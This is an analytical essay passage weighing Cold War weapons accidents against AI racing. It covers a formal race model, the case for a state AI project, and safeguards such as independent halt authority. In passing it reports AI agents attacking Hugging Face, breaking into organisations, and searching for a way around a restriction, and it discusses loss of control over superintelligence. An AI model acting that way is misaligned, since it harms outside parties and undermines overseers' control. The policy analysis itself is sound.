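The sixth premise is that state-run AI programs would face the same pressures as the Cold War weapons programs and respond in the same way. Many writers on AI accept some version of this premise, but those who mention any of the four accidents usually write only a sentence or two about each.

### How AI writers use the accidents

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for CNAS, a Washington think tank. He accepted that the American military should try to stay technologically ahead of its adversaries. But he argued that a lead deters only attacks and does not prevent accidents, and that rivals soon copy new technology and may handle it less carefully. Danzig expected the American security establishment to lose control of its own creations "on a number of occasions". The report's executive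 summary refers to experience with nuclear weapons in general and names no particular accident.

Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), an article based on an interview with Danzig, does name one, Castle Bravo, which it describes as a test that exceeded its estimated yield and contaminated over 600 people. The number matches the count by Kunkle and Ristvet, whose report exposes "legends and lore" about the test, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. But the unexpected yield only partly explains the contamination. Wind also determines where fallout lands, so a bomb of the predicted size could have contaminated the islands too, though less heavily.

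The yield itself was an unrecognised risk. More than half of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which the designers had treated as inert. Instead, it produced extra tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. Nobody had decided to accept a 15-megaton explosion, so the designers' mistake supports Danzig's point about complex technology better than it supports a claim about reckless racing.

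Hendrycks and colleagues write that investigations traced the Sverdlovsk leak to a procedural failure and poor maintenance. They state this too confidently, because the story of the missing filter is second-hand, but their point about the lack of competitive pressure still holds.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, argued in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that it will fall behind. He took his main historical lesson from computer networks, whose designers left security for later. Scharre does not think an AI arms race is under way, as he explained in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" over which military can make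 use of the technology. He told TIME that his concern about accidents is a minority view among national security officials, who tend to put staying ahead first.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024) relies on deterrence theory and game theory more than on past accidents. Katzke and Futerman grant the usual argument for racing, that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. From this they conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous. A rival facing such an advantage would have reason to attack before it was too late, and a system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, a few people would hold enormous power over their own country.

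They also quote the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test. The quotation comes from a 1959 magazine article, published long after the event. If it is accurate, it shows that a senior figure in a rushed program could identify a risk he would not take even to avoid defeat.

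More recent work has moved further from the accidents. A commentary in Foreign Affairs (2023) warns that Beijing's desire for quick progress has invited disaster before. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These claims are about how governments treat one another, so accidents involving a waste tank or a missing filter are little help in judging them.

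### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

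A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the other teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Lowering *s* a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. With *n* teams, the two effects balance at

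*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

At this level, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions.

Suppose two states with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at *s* = 0.8. If one lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now 0.01 less likely to end well, so it loses 0.005. The cut leaves it better off overall, and its rival has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until *s* = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. By then the risk of disaster has risen from 20 to 50 percent, and neither state has a better chance of winning than before.

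The formula gives these risks for other numbers of teams, again with *µ* = 1:

| Teams | Risk with enmity 0.5 | Risk with enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

The percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts, but the direction of the effects matters. Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two states in the example learn their own and each other's capabilities. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, so its safety level becomes its lead divided by *e*. A leader far enough ahead can take full precautions without losing its lead, as the United States Navy could when it kept *Nautilus* at the dock to replace its pipes.

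Katzke and Futerman give a simpler example. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. In the inequality introduced earlier, with the harm *H* set at 1 and no domestic reason for speed, *pH* is 0.1, *V* is 0 and *R* is 0.2, so the choice is race-driven. If inspections reduced the 20 percent chance to less than 10 percent, the same government would wait.

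They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two numbers, which would contradict their description.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The main difficulty would then be verification.

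### Did the builders choose their risk?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every team knows exactly how much danger it is accepting. The leaders who had the damaged reactor at Mayak unloaded by hand came closest to knowing this, but they underestimated the radiation. Nedelin knowingly kept people beside a fuelled missile but did not know that a switch would start its engine. At Sverdlovsk, there is no good evidence that anyone chose to run the equipment without a filter.

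Suppose officials accept a 10 percent chance of disaster, and a danger they have not recognised adds an independent 10 percent. The actual risk is 19 percent. If the race ended, they might remove the danger they know about, but the other would remain unless the slower schedule gave someone time to find it. The accidents suggest that this unrecognised risk can be large, and the model leaves it out.

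The model also assumes that more safety always means less speed. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. The R-16 supports this objection, because the explosion caused a longer delay than the repair on the pad could have avoided. A well-informed racer would have drained the tanks. The danger came partly from Nedelin's poor judgment of his own interests, which a model of rational teams cannot capture.

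Finally, the model assumes that an AI disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else. At Mayak and Sverdlovsk, much of the harm fell on outsiders, and officials who escaped it had less reason to be careful. The model therefore probably understates how much risk officials would accept when an AI accident would mainly hurt outsiders. The historical record is a poorer guide to disasters that could kill everyone, since none of the four programs knowingly took a risk of that size.

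### Likenesses and differences

Like the weapons builders, AI developers understand little of what they are making. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI unfavourably with nuclear reactors, which rest on well-established theory, but the reactors and bombs of the early Cold War are a fairer comparison. In 1949, the leaders of the Soviet program did not know how radioactive their uranium slugs were, and in 1954 American designers were wrong about lithium-7. This likeness strengthens the inference that a rushed AI program would contain unrecognised risks, but it is weaker evidence about whether officials would accept the risks they did recognise.

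In both cases, the builders also judge the safety of their own work. The officials who investigated the R-16 and Windscale accidents had a stake in those weapons programs, and the Pentagon official who oversees removing obstacles to AI projects also advises the president on AI's dangers. Outsiders may also bear the consequences of a test they had no say in, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Both similarities strengthen the inference from the accidents to AI, because they make it easier for officials to set the harm *H* too low.

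The differences are harder to weigh. Software is much cheaper to test than a missile. Engineers could not test the R-16's membranes in advance, but a developer can run an AI model thousands of times before releasing it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward and, overnight, trained a model to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. There is no report that the mistake harmed anyone outside the company. If AI developers can find their errors with this little expense and harm, they can hurry with less danger, and the inference from the accidents to AI is weaker.

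But even when tests are cheap, people may not run the right ones. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software, attributes them to choices by senior procurement officials and contractors during development that set users up to fail. Danzig told Breaking Defense that military tests cannot really reproduce what an enemy will do. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes a warning that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI makes something new possible. The Pentagon's 30-day rule would put new models into service during that period. Tests can also cause accidents, as one did at Hugging Face.

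AI models are also easy to copy. A stolen or leaked model could spread until no one could recall it, and every copy would have the same faults, which could make an accident worse. Easy copying also makes a lead less valuable, because a rival that can steal or imitate a model within months will not stay behind for long. *R* in the inequality should then be small, and officials should have less reason to accept danger. Whether copying strengthens or weakens the inference depends on whether officials recognize this, and those who speak of one decisive race apparently do not.

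AI failures may also spread much further. The spores at Sverdlovsk killed people in a strip four kilometres long, but a faulty AI system on a network could damage many countries, including the one that built it. This wider reach would make mistakes more harmful, but it does not make the analogy more accurate and may weaken it, because officials who share a danger have a selfish reason to be careful. That reason is unreliable, as Nedelin's death beside his own missile shows.

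The inference is weakest where private companies lead AI development. The accidents are evidence about how ministers, generals and plant directors behave, and most of the people who decide how fast to train an AI model are none of these. Companies may also cut corners, but they would do so to win customers and investors, and lawsuits or competitors may restrain them in ways that no Soviet plant experienced. The evidence from the accidents therefore applies more directly to how a government buys and uses AI than to how companies develop it.

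An AI system may also act in ways its makers do not want. Danzig told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons cannot think for themselves, copy themselves or change the code that controls them. The R-16's sequencer started an engine at the wrong moment, but it was only following its wiring. An AI agent can search for a way around a restriction, as one of OpenAI's did in September 2026. This difference is a strong reason for caution, but it weakens the inference from the Cold War to AI. None of the four accidents involved a machine that worked against the precautions around it, so they are not evidence of how well officials would cope with one.

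### The case for a state project

Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want the state to take charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to be as important militarily as nuclear weapons, and thought a private start-up could neither protect it from foreign spies nor be trusted to command it. He argued that a government project could keep secrets better and put the system under a chain of command and the law. He also thought a secure lead of a year or two would leave time to solve safety problems, but a lead of two months would not.

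The model partly supports this. If five companies compete with an enmity of 1, the risk in the model is 80 percent. If governments merged them into two national projects with the same enmity, it would fall to 50 percent, and a single international project would remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest something close to a single international project, a joint effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They argue that private companies may never adequately account for the harm they impose on others, so direct public control may eventually be necessary.

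Governments have also shown that they can impose discipline, as Rickover did with naval reactors. The United States has had many accidents with nuclear weapons, including two bombs that fell on North Carolina, but none has caused a nuclear explosion, partly because engineers built in physical safeguards. A state project could use the same classified expertise to test whether a model helps people build weapons. Private development is not reassuring either, since companies' AI agents broke into other organisations several times in 2026.

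Moving slowly is also dangerous. In a passage quoted by the Atlantic Council, Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Laura Resnik Samotin write that the United States could build systems that cause deadly accidents if it moves too fast, but they consider being overtaken the larger risk. A government that falls behind would also have less influence over the safety standards of whoever is ahead.

These are serious arguments, but all four accidents happened in state programs that had no commercial competitors. State control did not end competition even within the Soviet Union, where Yangel was racing Korolev and the army fought Biopreparat for control of anthrax production. Despite extraordinary security, the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security could discourage talented people from joining a project, and that concentrating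 the work would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Nationalisation could also increase enmity, because a government that expects defeat to end its independence has much more to fear from losing than a company, which can lose to a rival and survive. In the model, the risk depends on the product *en*, so having fewer teams reduces the risk only if they do not become proportionately more hostile. Five companies with an enmity of 0.3 produce a risk of 33 percent, while two governments with an enmity of 1 produce 50 percent.

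The promised lead is another weak point. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival who expected to lose would have reason to sabotage or attack the project. A rival would hold back only if it thought it could still win, and then the race would be too close to leave the leader any spare time for safety. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, but Aschenbrenner assumes this too.

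A state project could be safer than several companies if someone independent of its leaders could stop it and its mistakes did not stay secret. The Soviet record shows that state control does not guarantee either condition.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The safeguard that the R-16 explosion most clearly suggests is an official with the authority to stop work. Titov and Sokolov could only advise Nedelin, and he ignored them. Draining the missile would have delayed the launch by about a month. In an AI program, the equivalent would be an official who can halt a training run or withdraw a model from use, and who does not report to the program's head. The program would lose no time unless the official used this power, and then it might lose days or weeks.

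No government has publicly given anyone such power over its own advanced AI work. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 gives senior officials part of this power by requiring them to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which is when an independent check matters most. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw general-purpose models on the market, but it does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for defence or national security.

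An order to halt also requires a system that can be stopped. Danzig proposed built-in off switches like the one that shut down Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iran's nuclear program, after a set time. Scharre calls for "circuit breakers", the stock exchange term for rules that stop trading when prices fall too fast. Even a clear order can be reversed by mistake. After an American Patriot missile shot down a British jet in Iraq in 2003, the US Army took its Patriot batteries off automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and switched back to automatic, and another missile killed an American pilot.

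Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons when its designers had predicted five to six, which suggests planning for the worst estimate instead of the most likely one. But even the worst estimate is too low if the calculation omits a reaction, as the designers omitted the one in lithium-7, so planners also need a safety margin, meaning extra protection against errors they have not thought of. At Bikini, this margin could have meant waiting for a wind that would carry fallout away from inhabited islands, or moving people off the nearest of them, as the Navy had done in 1946 before much smaller tests. Either would probably have delayed the test by days or weeks. For AI, it means containing a new model as though it were more capable than its makers expect, which slows every experiment a little.

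Setting a safety margin also requires deciding how much danger is acceptable. In 1955, an Army study argued that the United States should tolerate accidental nuclear explosions on its own soil about as often as comparable natural disasters. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces today's risk limits for defence systems to analyses of that era and points out that governments have not agreed on any for AI. It objects that AI companies and safety organisations are setting their own limits, distorted by talk of an arms race. The nearest thing to worst-case planning in a government program is a checklist from IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, which Breaking Defense reported in 2018. Before starting a project, IARPA managers had to ask whether they would regret developing the technology if someone leaked or stole it. The questions mainly concern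 rivals and terrorists, so they would not necessarily have caught an error like the one at Bikini.

Mayak is the best argument for funding safety work before output. Some of that work, such as putting flow meters on the waste outlet and digging wells for the villages, would not have slowed the reactors. A working treatment plant might have delayed the first bomb by many months, and it is hard to imagine Stalin agreeing to wait. The delays from AI safety work probably vary in the same way. Recording what agents do takes little time, but finishing research on how to control a system before building it could take years. Danzig argues for doing safety work early because it may be impossible to regain control of a technology after a country has come to depend on it.

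Several governments fund AI safety research, and Britain has an institute that tests companies' models. But none of these governments has publicly made spending on its own AI program conditional on completing safety work. The deadlines in the Genesis order, for example, do not depend on safety work being finished.

Sharing accident reports with rivals would take the least time. Danzig recommended agreed reporting systems and joint plans for emergencies, because a computer virus or pathogen that one country releases by accident can harm another. The main drawback is that reports can reveal how advanced a program is, and in the model, learning how capable a rival is can make a close race more dangerous. A report should therefore explain what went wrong without revealing the program's progress, which is often possible, as it would have been at Sverdlovsk.

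The new channel for AI incidents between the United States and China is the closest any states have come to adopting this safeguard for AI. A Cold War precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. Both were still adding to their arsenals, so they did not have to end the arms race first.
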